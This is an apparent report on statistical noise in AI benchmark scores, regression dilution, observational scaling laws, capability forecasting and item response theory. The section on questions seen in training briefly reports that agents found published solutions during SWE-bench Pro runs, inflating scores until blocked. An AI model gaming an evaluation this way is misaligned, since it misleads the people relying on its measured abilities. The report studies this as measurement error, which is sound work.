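GPQA Diamond is a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions. At 70% correct, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.7 \times 0.3/198}$, or 3.3 percentage points. If the models' true scores have an SD of 10 points, the reliability ratio is $100/(100 + 10.6) = 0.90$. If the SD is only 3 points, as it might be among closely matched models, the ratio is 0.46, and OLS would underestimate the slope by more than half.

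These ratios are rough lower bounds, because the binomial formula counts shared difficulty as noise. Every model answers the same 198 questions, and a hard set lowers all their scores. Let $D$ be the variance, across questions, of a model's chance of answering correctly. Let $R$ be the variance between repeated answers to the same question, averaged over questions, and let $c$ be the correlation between two models in which questions they find hard. The binomial variance is $(D + R)/n$, but the part specific to one model is only

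$$\text{var}(u) = \frac{(1-c)D + R/K}{n},$$

where $K$ is the number of runs per question.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, estimated these parts from more than 100,000 pairs of models. On most benchmarks, the difference between two similar models had a variance of about $p(1-p)/n$, half of what two independent binomial errors would give. The noise specific to each model therefore has about half the binomial variance. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, each model answered each problem about 1,000 times. The choice of questions typically contributed less than half as much to the standard error of a difference between models as the variation between a model's answers to the same question. Averaging over enough runs would therefore remove most of the model-specific noise on MATH500.

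The table applies these results to the GPQA Diamond example. The last row assumes that specific noise is split between questions and runs in the same proportion as on MATH500, with the question part at its upper limit.

| Noise estimate | SE (points) | Reliability, true SD of 10 | Reliability, true SD of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binomial formula | 3.3 | 0.90 | 0.46 |
| Specific noise, one run | 2.3 | 0.95 | 0.63 |
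| Specific noise, average of eight runs | 1.3 | 0.98 | 0.85 |

Using the wrong row can badly distort the corrected slope. With one run each, the closely matched models' scores would have a variance of $9 + 5.3 = 14.3$. Subtracting the specific noise variance of 5.3 recovers the true slope. Subtracting the binomial variance of 10.6 instead leaves only 3.7, which makes the corrected slope 2.4 times the true one.

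The binomial formula can also understate the error, because questions often come in groups. In DROP, a reading test, several questions share a passage, so a model that misunderstands the passage may get them all wrong. Miller found that allowing for this tripled the standard error on DROP. On MGSM, which has 250 mathematics questions, each in ten languages, it raised the standard error by a factor of 1.88, so the 2,500 questions carry about as much information as 700 independent ones. Some of this extra error is shared between models, because a confusing passage probably confuses most of them.

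Whether the choice of questions counts as noise depends on how the predictor is defined. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes accuracy on the benchmark itself from accuracy on similar questions in general. If the predictor is accuracy on these exact 198 questions, only variation between runs is noise, and questions that happen to suit one model add to the residual scatter. The two definitions imply different "true" slopes, but they give the same OLS prediction for a target from the same population with the same test and number of runs.

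### Variation between runs

Language models usually choose each word partly at random. In agent tests, where a model uses tools over many steps, a small early difference can lead to a different result.

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured how much scores vary between runs on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software problems with automated tests for checking each fix. They tested three models, each with two scaffolds (the software that gives a model its tools and runs it step by step) and at two temperatures (a setting for how randomly the model picks words). They ran each of the 12 configurations ten times, for 60,000 attempts in total. The SD between runs was 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. The gap between a configuration's best and worst runs was 2.2 to 6.0 points.

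A run-to-run SD of 1.5 points gives a reliability ratio of 0.98 if models' true scores have an SD of 10 points, and 0.80 if that SD is 3 points. These ratios count only variation between runs as noise. In one configuration with an average score of 34.4%, the run-to-run SD was 1.5 points and the binomial standard error was 2.1 points. Variation between runs therefore made up about half of the binomial variance, in line with Wang's results.

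Setting the temperature to zero, which should make a model pick the most likely token (a word or piece of a word) every time, did not remove the variation. Rounding errors and the way servers group requests still produced small differences. In one pair of runs, the model's reasoning was identical for the first 93 tokens, then differed slightly in how it planned to search the code. One run fixed the problem and the other failed. The lower temperature also reduced one agent's average score from 31.4% to 20.4%, so it changed what the test measured without making the test more precise. Miller had advised against changing the temperature to reduce noise, partly for this reason.

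Averaging several runs is safer. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that an evaluator needs about nine runs per agent to detect a 2-point improvement on the same tasks, and 36 to detect a 1-point improvement. In Miller's example of a 198-question test, sampling ten answers per question instead of one reduces the smallest reliably detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. That calculation uses a variance of 1/9, but its own assumptions imply 1/12, which changes the figures to 12.9 and 6.8 points.

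An SD estimated from ten overall scores is accurate only to within about 24%, so some of the range from 0.7 to 1.8 is probably due to chance. Wang recommends calculating the variance between answers to each question and then averaging over questions. In a simulation with 100 questions and five runs, the variance of this estimate was about 500 times smaller than that of an estimate from the five overall scores.

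Noise also differs between models on the same benchmark, because it comes mostly from test cases that a model passes only some of the time. *AgentLens* (2026) tested one mid-range model five times on 32 test cases. The model passed 15 every time, failed one every time, and had mixed results on the other 16. A much stronger or weaker model would have fewer test cases with mixed results, and therefore less noise.

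### Prompts, tools and computing resources

Repeating a test with the same set-up cannot reveal errors caused by the set-up. Suppose each developer tests its model with a different scaffold, and these differences add variation with an SD of 4 points to the scores, unrelated to ability. If the models are closely matched, with true scores that have an SD of 3 points, this alone lowers the reliability ratio to $9/(9+16) = 0.36$, however many questions and runs the developers use.

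A standard deviation of 4 points is plausible for this noise. The research group Epoch AI reports that changing the scaffold on SWE-bench Verified moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. Prompts mattered less on GPQA Diamond, where one model's average scores ranged from 74% to 80% across prompts and temperatures, about as much as repeated runs of a single set-up varied. Prompts can matter more elsewhere. *Brittlebench* (2026) reports that changes that preserved the input's meaning lowered scores by up to about 21% and accounted for up to half of the variance in performance.

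The computing resources available during a test can affect the score. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes tests of one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, under six limits on memory and processing power. The score was 6 points higher with no limits than with the strictest ones. Some of the gain came from fewer crashes, and some from solutions that needed more memory. On SWE-bench, five times the memory added only 1.54 points. The effect on Terminal-Bench varied between Anthropic's models, so giving every model the same limits would still leave some model-specific error. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench later used Anthropic's method to recalibrate the benchmark's limits on time, memory and processing power.

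Some set-up errors are systematic. Epoch AI tested open models through several companies that host them and counted failed requests as wrong answers. The hosts served newer models noticeably worse than established ones. This lowers new models' scores for reasons unrelated to their ability, which matters to forecasters because they are usually predicting the scores of new models.

*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on using AI models to grade language learners, distinguishes relative error, which changes the order of the things being scored, from absolute error, which also includes shifts common to all of them. A forecaster needs relative error to estimate dilution when every model had the same set-up. If the target had a different set-up, the common shifts matter too.

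### Faulty questions and graders

A question with a wrong answer key usually lowers the score of every model that answers it correctly. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) examined 598 images from a difficult image-recognition benchmark. Accepting corrected labels alongside the originals raised the best model's accuracy by 10.5 points but hardly changed the ranking. Kendall's rank correlation was 0.90, meaning about 95% of pairs of models kept their order, so most of the error was shared across models.

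If a fraction $f$ of the questions is impossible for every model, a model with a true score of $x$ gets $(1-f)x$. Strong models lose more points than weak ones, so the scores move closer together. This makes the fitted line steeper by a factor of $1/(1-f)$, whereas regression dilution flattens it, and adds no scatter. Predictions stay correct if the target is scored on the same faulty test.

Models can still pass some faulty coding tasks. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that one of its models did not solve consistently. Experienced engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or about 16% of the benchmark. Many tests required details that the task description never mentioned, such as a particular function name. Models with equally good solutions can therefore get different results depending on whether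 they guess the name, which adds model-specific error to their scores.

OpenAI recommended a replacement, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. Some tests reject correct solutions, while others accept incomplete ones. The best pass rate on the 731 public tasks had reached 80.3%, so if 30% of those are broken, the best model must have passed at least a third of the broken ones.

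Many benchmarks use an AI model as the grader, and this grader may favour one model's style. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) points out that adding judges reduces this error but adding questions does not. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found that ordinary 95% intervals contained the correct value less often as the number of questions grew. More questions narrow the interval without reducing the error from the judge and prompt.

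### Questions seen in training

A model that has seen a benchmark's questions in training may score well without having the ability the benchmark is meant to measure. OpenAI's February audit tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for knowledge of SWE-bench Verified. For at least some tasks, each model could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the task text. One of OpenAI's models had also solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible as written. If exposure to the tasks in training explained all 31, it would have added 6 points to that model's score.

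Agreement with wrong answer keys is another sign of exposure, because ability alone should not produce it. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land (2026) found that one reward model (a model that scores other models' answers) agreed with detected wrong labels 78% of the time, compared with 38% for similar models. Land considers this consistent with either exposure or excessive tuning to the benchmark.

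Some agents can also find published solutions during the test. When the coding company Cursor blocked two ways of doing this on SWE-bench Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 Max's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and that of Cursor's own Composer 2.5 from 74.7% to 54.0%. The gap between them widened from 12 to 19 points, so the error differed substantially between the two models.

If such inflation varies between models independently of their ability and the response, it flattens the line as random noise does. If it is larger for newer models, the forecast for a new model will also be too high. A target with 5 points more inflation than the ensemble average gets a forecast that is $5b$ too high, and repeated runs will not reveal this because every run includes the inflation.

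### Scores near 0% and 100%

The binomial standard error shrinks as a score approaches 0% or 100% and is zero at both ends, so a score of 20 out of 20 appears to have no uncertainty. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated small benchmarks with known true accuracies. With 100 questions, 95% intervals based on the usual standard error contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian interval. For 20 correct answers out of 20, the 95% Wilson interval runs from 84% to 100%.

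Forecasters sometimes replace a score with its logit, $\ln[p/(1-p)]$, which has no upper or lower limit and can turn an S-shaped relation into a straight line. The logit stretches a small change in $p$ by a factor of $1/[p(1-p)]$. Multiplying the binomial standard error by this factor gives

$$\text{SE}_{\text{logit}} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{n\,p(1-p)}}.$$

The noise now grows towards the ends, as the table shows for 198 questions.

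| True score | SE in percentage points | SE in logits |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.6 | 0.14 |
| 70% | 3.3 | 0.16 |
| 90% | 2.1 | 0.24 |
| 95% | 1.5 | 0.33 |
| 99% | 0.7 | 0.71 |

The transform stretches small true differences and noise by the same factor, so neighbouring models are no harder to tell apart. But after the transform, it is badly wrong to use a single noise variance for the whole ensemble. If half the models score about 70% and half about 99%, the models near 99% contribute 95% of the total noise variance. They also lie at the end of the plot, where they have the most leverage.

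The approximation breaks down near 100%. A model with a true score of 99% has a 14% chance of answering all 198 questions correctly, which gives an infinite logit. A common fix is to add half a question to both the right and wrong counts. A perfect score then has a logit of 5.98, but a single mistake lowers it to 4.88, whereas near 70% one more mistake lowers the logit by only 0.02.

Shared errors also become harmful after a logit transform. Suppose 5% of the answer keys are wrong and no model matches them. Models with true scores of 95% and 99% then get about 90% and 94%. The difference between the models shrinks from 1.65 logits to 0.54, although each lost only 5% of its score.

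The lower limit on a multiple-choice test is the score from guessing, which averages 25% when each question has four options. If models that know nothing guess independently on 198 questions, their scores have a standard deviation of about 3 points. None of that variation reflects differences in knowledge, so the reliability ratio among these models is zero.

### Noise among leading models

A Terminal-Bench leaderboard published by the data company Snorkel AI lists ten leading agents with scores from 77.3% to 84.7% and 95% intervals from ±2.1 to ±3 points. The scores have a variance of 6.2 and the intervals imply an average noise variance of 1.5, so the reliability ratio is about 0.75.

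The real ratio may be lower. Wang notes that Terminal-Bench's developers based their intervals only on variation between runs, although the benchmark had fewer than 100 tasks. If the leaderboard's intervals are calculated the same way, they omit the error from the choice of tasks. The agents also use different scaffolds, which account for some of the apparent spread between models.

A handful of models is too few to estimate the reliability ratio precisely. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) calculated a similar coefficient for five leading models on safety benchmarks. The estimate was 0.25, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.88, and dropping one benchmark raised it to 0.58. Most of what the calculation counted as error came from models doing well on one benchmark and badly on another. This variation is error if the goal is a single measure of safety, but a forecaster using one benchmark as the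 predictor would treat it as a real difference between models.

Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, tested whether noisier benchmarks are harder to forecast. They used small models to predict the scores of a 13-billion-parameter model on 30 benchmarks. They measured noise as the SD of the large model's score over the last 30 saved versions from its training, divided by the average score. The correlation between this noise and the size of the prediction error was 0.65. This noise is in the response variable, so it makes the outcome harder to predict but does not flatten the fitted line. In a separate test, they used the ranking of small models trained on 25 different data sets to predict the ranking of larger ones. The ratio of the spread of scores to the noise had a correlation of 0.79 with how often the predicted order was right, while neither quantity alone was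 a good predictor.

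## Forecasting AI capabilities from benchmark scores across models

Training a series of AI models just to see how ability grows with size is expensive, so many forecasters fit a curve across models that others have already built. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) developed a method for this in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*. An ordinary scaling law describes how one series of models improves as its developer uses more computing power for training, while an observational scaling law uses published test scores to cover many series at once.

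### From easy benchmarks to a harder task

Ruan and colleagues collected 77 base models, which are language models trained to predict text but not trained further as assistants. The models belong to 21 families, each trained by one developer in much the same way at different sizes, such as Llama-2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The researchers used scores on eight benchmarks covering knowledge, common sense, truthfulness, mathematics, programming and several languages. When the harder task was arithmetic, they dropped the mathematics benchmark because including it would have made the prediction too easy.

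The first step reduces the eight scores to three numbers. Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of scores that varies most between models, then a second weighted sum that captures most of the remaining variation, and so on:

$$S_{mk} = \sum_i \gamma_{ki}\,(B_{mi} - \bar{B}_i).$$

Here $B_{mi}$ is the score of model $m$ on benchmark $i$, $\bar{B}_i$ is the average score on that benchmark, and $\gamma_{ki}$ is the benchmark's weight in component $k$. The first component is roughly an average of all the benchmarks and accounts for nearly 80% of the variance. The second emphasises mathematics and coding, and the third mainly reflects programming. Together the three account for about 97%.

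The second step relates the components to training compute, $C$, which is the total number of arithmetic operations used in training. Within each family $f$, a component rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of compute:

$$S_{mk} \approx \nu_{fk} + \theta_{fk}\log C_m.$$

For the first component, this line explains more than 90% of the variance within a family. The intercept and slope differ between families because some developers get more ability out of the same compute.

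The third step fits an S-shaped curve across all the families. If $Y$ is accuracy on the harder task,

$$\text{logit}(Y_m) = \alpha + \beta_1 S_{m1} + \beta_2 S_{m2} + \beta_3 S_{m3}.$$

Ruan and colleagues fitted this by least squares. To make the curve easier to read, they converted the right-hand side into the compute that a Llama-2 model would need to match the model's scores. For a task that involves unscrambling words, the result was

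$$\text{logit}(Y) = 2.00\,\log_{10}\bar{C} - 6.11,$$

with $\bar{C}$ in units of $10^{21}$ operations. The smallest Llama-2 model has a $\bar{C}$ of about 84, which gives an accuracy of 9%. The largest has ten times as much, which gives 44%.

The curve takes a set of benchmark scores as input and uses compute only to label the axis. The method can therefore predict performance on the harder task only for an existing model that has scores on the easier benchmarks. Forecasting a future model requires first predicting its components from its expected compute or release date.

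### Tests on stronger and newer models

Ruan and colleagues fitted the curves to the 47 models with no more training compute than the smallest Llama-2 model, then predicted the other 30. They chose tasks that earlier researchers had called emergent, meaning the ability seemed to appear suddenly above a certain size. Predictions from the components were much more accurate than predictions from compute. The supposed jumps were smooth but steep curves, which look like jumps when a plot contains only a few models.

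They also predicted performance on AgentBench and AgentBoard, two collections of tasks in which a model acts over many steps. The models were assistants, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, and the researchers held out the top 10% on each benchmark. The predictions were close, but this is a much smaller test, since 10% of the 27 models in the data is about three. When they held out 20% of the AgentBench models, the curve somewhat underestimated the stronger ones.

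The best evidence comes from predictions that the researchers could not adjust afterwards, because they published their fitted formulas in May 2024 and tested them that September on newer models. The test covered 20 models from eight families, including Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters. The formulas again predicted performance well on the emergent tasks, but they were less accurate on school mathematics problems answered without step-by-step reasoning. Many of the new families, such as Llama 3.1, Qwen2, Gemma 2 and Yi-1.5, were successors to families already in the ensemble, so the test was easier than predicting the performance of a model from an unfamiliar developer.

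### What later research supports

The idea that a few numbers can summarise many benchmarks has held up. The 2026 system that fills gaps in a table of 84 models' scores relies on the same overlap between benchmarks, although its errors suggest that the relations between scores drift over time.

Later work gives less reason to expect pretraining loss to predict task performance. Lourie and colleagues grouped the 28 tasks that lacked a close linear fit by how their scores behaved. On some, larger models did worse, or scores rose and then fell. On others, scores were noisy, showed no trend, or jumped suddenly.

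The results also depended on the text used to measure loss. On HellaSwag, a common-sense benchmark, models trained on two collections of web text followed the same curve when Lourie and colleagues measured loss on web text. When they measured it on computer code, the curves separated and one collection looked much better. On CoQA, a question-answering test, switching from web text to code reversed which collection looked better.

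They also compared ten tasks that appeared in two earlier studies and found that the trends for three of them clearly differed between the studies. For one of the three, BoolQ, they explain that the models in one study covered too small a range of loss for the trend to show. A narrow range both hides a relation and lowers the reliability ratio, because the real differences between the models are small compared with everything else that affects their scores.

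These results help explain why Ruan and colleagues needed a separate compute line for each model family, though they do not refute observational scaling laws, which predict from benchmark scores instead of loss. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), a review of this research, cites evidence that loss tracks ability closely as long as the training data stay the same, even if model size and design change. Families differ in training data, so a relation that holds closely within one family can shift in another.

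### What combining benchmarks removes

The component analysis and the curve fit both treat every score as exact, including those of the target, because neither has a term for noise.

This does little harm to the first component. The squared weights in each component add up to 1, so if the eight benchmarks have independent noise with equal variance, every component has that same noise variance, while the real differences between models are concentrated in the first. The five components that Ruan and colleagues discarded together contain about 3% of the total variance, so noise in each component can make up at most about 0.6% of the total variance. The first component, with 80% of the variance, would then have a reliability ratio of at least 0.99. A third component with 5% of the variance could have a ratio as low as 0.88.

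Some tasks depend heavily on the less reliable components. In the formula for three-digit subtraction, the coefficients of the three components are 6.0, 8.7 and 39.6. When the formula is written in terms of the original benchmarks, it multiplies the score on HumanEval, a programming test with 164 problems, by 20.4. Solving one more problem therefore raises the predicted accuracy from 50% to 53%. If a model solves 20% of the problems, its score has a binomial standard error of 3.1 percentage points, enough to move the prediction from 50% to 65%.

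This noise flattens the fitted curve very little because the models' scores vary widely. Across the roughly 66 models with legible HumanEval scores in the published table, the scores have an SD of about 16 points and a reliability ratio of about 0.97. The ratio would be much lower for an ensemble of only recent leading models.

Combining benchmarks does not remove errors that affect all of a model's scores. Suppose each score has independent noise with an SD of 3 points and an error with an SD of 2 points that is the same on every benchmark. Averaging eight benchmarks reduces the total SD from 3.6 to 2.3 points, but adding more benchmarks cannot bring it below 2. Leaked test questions and training data that resemble exam questions can both cause this kind of error. Ruan and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions do not account for leaked questions.

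Shared errors can also make two measures of ability appear to confirm each other. The essay *General capability* argues that when two capability indices start rising faster at the same time, the cause could be a shared flaw in how people build benchmarks rather than a real change in the models.

The agent forecasts also combine benchmark scores from different kinds of sources. Scores for most open models came from public leaderboards with standard procedures, while most scores for the target models, GPT-4 and Claude 2, came from their developers' own reports. If those developers used more favourable set-ups, the targets' scores were too high relative to the rest of the ensemble.

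### How many independent families remain

The 21 families come from only 12 developers. Meta built six of the families and 25 of the 77 models. Models from one family share training data and methods, so they tend to lie on the same side of the fitted curve.

The design effect indicates how much this matters. If the residuals of any two models in a family have a correlation of 0.5, the 77 models carry about as much information about the average height of the curve as 27 independent models. If the correlation extends to all models from the same developer, the equivalent number falls to about 11. The 47 weaker models used for fitting come from 15 families and are equivalent to about 16 independent ones.

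Ruan and colleagues found something consistent with this when they tried to use their method with fewer models. Curves fitted to 12 carefully chosen models were almost as accurate as curves fitted to all 47, so most of the other 35 added little. Curves fitted to randomly chosen models were much less accurate, even with 16 models.

Most of the families have only two to five models. Three points from two unrelated variables have an $R^2$ above 0.9 about a fifth of the time, so a close fit in one small family means little, although the same pattern in family after family is hard to explain by chance. Predictions from a single family also need very wide intervals, because the $t$ multiplier for a 90% interval is 6.3 with three models and 2.4 with five. Ruan and colleagues extrapolated within two larger families, Qwen1.5 and OPT, and in each family the predictions were accurate on one task but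 not on another.

A demanding test of the method would leave out all of one developer's models at once. Otherwise, models closely related to the target are used to fit the curve that predicts it.

### What the published intervals cover

Ruan and colleagues show 95% "confidence intervals" for some of their curves and report that the observed scores fall within them. An ordinary 95% confidence band leaves out the scatter of scores around the curve, so with 47 models and four or five fitted parameters, it should contain only about half of the models' scores. The published intervals therefore probably include the scatter, despite their name, or are wide for some other reason.

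Even a proper prediction interval would make the usual assumptions that the models are independent, their scores are exact and the target follows the ensemble's relation. The intervals do widen when few models score above chance, as on a task with questions in Persian. This is sensible because the estimate of where the curve rises steeply then depends on a handful of models.

### Frontier models beyond the ensemble

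A new leading model is the case in which dilution does most harm, because the fitted curve discounts its score towards the average of the old ensemble. As with any target from a population with a higher average, the forecast is too low by

$$(1-\rho)\,b \times (\text{difference in averages}).$$

Suppose the new generation averages 3 SDs above the ensemble on the predictor, and the true slope is 1.5 logits per SD. The table shows the forecast for a model whose correct prediction is 50%.

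| Reliability ratio | Shortfall in logits | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 0.14 | 47% |
| 0.90 | 0.45 | 39% |
| 0.75 | 1.13 | 25% |

The forecast falls only slightly short when the ensemble is as varied as that of Ruan and colleagues. When the reliability ratio is 0.75, roughly the value for the ten leading agents on the Terminal-Bench leaderboard, the forecast is half what it should be.

Forecasters often pick the target model because it has just topped a leaderboard, in which case its score probably includes some luck. The score should then be shrunk towards the average of the model's own generation, which is much closer to it than the average of the old ensemble.

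A two-step forecast from the release date has the same problem for a slightly different reason. The first step predicts the average ability of models released on a given date, and lucky noise doesn't inflate this average. If the second step uses a curve fitted to noisy scores, it still discounts the average for such noise.

Benchmarks with a maximum score also limit the forecast. The component analysis uses raw percentages, so once models score near the maximum, large gains in ability barely change the components. The published AgentBench formula predicts about 39% for GPT-4 and 62% for a model with perfect scores on every input benchmark, so no later model could get a forecast much higher than 62%, however capable it was. Using harder benchmarks as predictors would solve this, but older models all score near zero on those, which leaves fewer models for fitting the curve.

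Regression dilution and saturated benchmarks both make forecasts for frontier models too low, which fits the underestimates on AgentBench. Leaked questions raise forecasts instead, because they inflate the target model's scores on the easier tests.

### Errors in training compute

For open models, Ruan and colleagues estimated training compute as

$$C \approx 6ND,$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of tokens in the training data. The factor of 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. For the smallest Llama-2 model, with 7 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens, this gives $8.4 \times 10^{22}$.

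Errors in these compute estimates affect forecasts that start from compute, such as a forecast for a planned model, but not predictions from benchmark scores. If $\log_{10} C$ has an SD of 1 across the ensemble and the estimates are typically off by a factor of two, the reliability ratio is 0.92. Among a few leading models whose real compute differs by only about a factor of two, the same errors would reduce it to 0.5.

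If an estimate is wrong by the same factor for every model in a family, the slope within that family stays correct and only the intercept shifts. Some outside estimates have Berkson-like errors. For example, assigning one typical value to every model of a certain type adds scatter without flattening the line.

An error in the estimate of the target model's own compute changes its forecast. On the word-unscrambling curve, underestimating compute by a factor of three lowers the forecast by 0.95 logits, for example from 72% to 50%. The subtraction curve is steeper, rising 5.5 logits for each tenfold increase in compute, so underestimating compute by only a factor of two lowers a forecast of 84% to 50%.

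The formula also misses some of the compute. The Phi models looked unusually efficient, probably because the estimate left out the compute used to generate their artificial training data. For assistants, Ruan and colleagues counted only the first stage of training, because later stages were then a small fraction of the total. Developers have since put much more effort into reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success, so leaving out the later stages now makes the estimate less accurate.

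### Forecasts scored against later models

Forecasts are easiest when one team controls the whole experiment. In *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (2024), Bhagia, Liu and colleagues trained a series of small models and used them to predict the scores of two larger ones, with 7 and 13 billion parameters. On four of eight tasks, the predictions were within 2 points of the actual scores. On the other four, the average error was 6.9 points. Scores on those four tasks also varied more between neighbouring saved versions of the same model, so some of the error was noise in the scores themselves, which a better curve could not remove.

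In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) tried to predict the benchmark scores of future models. They compared six methods, each of which predicted the score from either compute or release date, directly or through an intermediate measure of ability. The intermediate measure was either the first principal component or an Elo rating, which is calculated from people's choices between two chatbots' answers. They tested the methods on 38 models by fitting them to the older models and predicting the scores of the newer ones.

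For their main forecasts, they predicted Elo ratings from release dates and then benchmark scores from Elo ratings. This avoided the need for compute figures, which are unknown for most leading models. The table gives their early-2025 forecasts for January 2026. "Simple set-up" means an agent built without much effort to improve the model's performance.

| Benchmark | Simple set-up | Best agents |
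|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 54% | 87% |
| Cybench (computer security) | 55% | 66% |
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks) | – | 0.73 |

The forecast of 87% for the best agents on SWE-bench Verified was somewhat too high. In November 2025, Anthropic reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5, close to the best published score. The 6-point gap is more than three times the binomial standard error for 500 problems, so chance is unlikely to explain it. Faulty problems are a more plausible explanation, because OpenAI's audit later found serious faults in about 16% of the benchmark, and an agent would have needed to pass some of those problems to reach 87%. An S-shaped curve that rises to 100% does not account for these faults.

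Pimpale and colleagues calculated their intervals with a bootstrap and warned that the sample was small. A bootstrap of the fitted curves does not by itself include the scatter of a new model around them. In a two-step forecast, that scatter enters twice:

$$\text{total variance} = b^2\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 + \text{uncertainty of the two fits},$$

where $\sigma_1$ is the scatter of Elo ratings around their trend over time, $\sigma_2$ is the scatter of benchmark scores at a given rating, and $b$ is the slope of the second curve. A forecaster who treats the predicted rating as exact leaves out the first term.

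The trend over time can also change. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks, began rising 90% faster in April 2024. Extending the earlier trend for two more years would have underestimated progress by 1.8 years' worth at the old rate. Epoch AI notes that the change roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and the growing use of reinforcement learning.

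### Perplexity as a limit on AI development

A single predictor may soon guide decisions about which models developers can build. In November 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), proposed comparing developers' progress using perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of training. It suggested common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would not cross until they could better understand and monitor AI behaviour. Anthropic's reply, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), said that the logarithm of perplexity, or pretraining loss, is an excellent research tool but has drawbacks as a limit, partly because it misses the effects of reinforcement learning. In Anthropic's figures, listed in *Anthropic の研究* (oaoage, 2026), GPT-4o, o1 and o3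 have almost the same loss, between 0.902 and 0.904, but score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's capability index. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss of 0.876 but scores only 137. A limit set at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. These counterexamples do not show how well loss predicts ability across all models. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes Anthropic's concern that a limit on loss would encourage developers to rely more on reinforcement learning, which would further weaken the relation between loss and ability. Loss is also hard to compare between companies, because Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per token (Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*).

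## Joint models of ability, task difficulty and progress over time

Test results for AI models, like repeated runs of climate models, are noisy measurements of unknown true values. Item response theory, which educational testers have used for decades, models both the true values and the noise. It gives every AI model an ability and every task a difficulty, and estimates all of them together from a table of passes and failures.

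### Ability minus difficulty

Let $\theta_m$ be the ability of AI model $m$, and $d_i$ the difficulty of task $i$. The chance of success, $P_{mi}$, follows

$$\text{logit}(P_{mi}) = a_i(\theta_m - d_i).$$

The slope $a_i$ sets how sharply task $i$ separates strong models from weak ones. With a slope of 1, a model succeeds 50% of the time when its ability equals the task's difficulty, 73% when its ability is one unit higher, and 88% when it is two units higher. If all tasks have the same slope, this is the Rasch model.

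Ability and difficulty affect the predictions only through the gap between them. Adding 10 to every ability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, as does doubling them all and halving the slopes. The data therefore cannot determine the scale's zero or unit, so the analyst has to choose both.

A task gives the most information about a model when its result is hard to guess. If the difficulties are known and the slopes are all 1, the standard error of an ability is roughly

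$$\text{SE}(\theta_m) \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{\sum_i P_{mi}(1-P_{mi})}}.$$

Suppose a strong model attempts 200 easy tasks, each with a 98% chance of success, and 14 hard ones, each with a 50% chance. The easy tasks add 3.9 to the information about the model's ability and the hard ones add 3.5, which gives a standard error of 0.37. More than half of the information comes from rare failures on easy tasks, so a few stray errors, a few broken tasks or the exact shape of the success curve near 100% can change the ability estimate a lot.

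A hierarchical version also treats the tasks as draws from a shared distribution, so that results on one task inform the estimates for others. Suppose success rates on similar tasks average 50%, with a standard deviation of 22 percentage points, and a model passes a new task on all three attempts. If the rates follow a beta distribution (a standard choice for proportions), the best estimate of the model's success rate on the new task is 71%, rather than the observed 100%. After 30 passes in 30 attempts, the estimate would be 94%.

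*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) is a general framework of this kind from the UK AI Security Institute. It is designed for nested results, such as attempts within tasks within subject areas, and for tests of advanced systems that are too expensive to repeat many times. The software reads logs from Inspect, a program for running AI evaluations. The *HiBayES* documentation tells users to explore their data and the candidate statistical models before they start. This matters because pooling helps only if the grouped tasks are alike.

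### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Most AI models have scores on only some benchmarks, and old and new models often have no benchmarks in common. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* combines the benchmarks by treating each one as a single item with its own difficulty and slope. The same method produces the Epoch Capabilities Index.

For example, suppose model A scores 80% on an easy benchmark and 20% on a hard one. With slopes of 1, those scores are 1.39 and −1.39 logits, so the hard benchmark is 2.77 logits more difficult. Model B was tested only on the hard benchmark and scored 60%, or 0.41 logits. Its expected score on the easy benchmark is therefore $0.41 + 2.77 = 3.18$ logits, or 96%.

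Model A is the only link between the two benchmarks here, so any error in its scores carries over to model B's forecast. If each benchmark has 100 questions, the link has a standard error of about 0.35 logits from sampling alone. Testing ten models on both benchmarks would reduce it to about 0.11. Comparing models released years apart may require several such links, and their errors add up.

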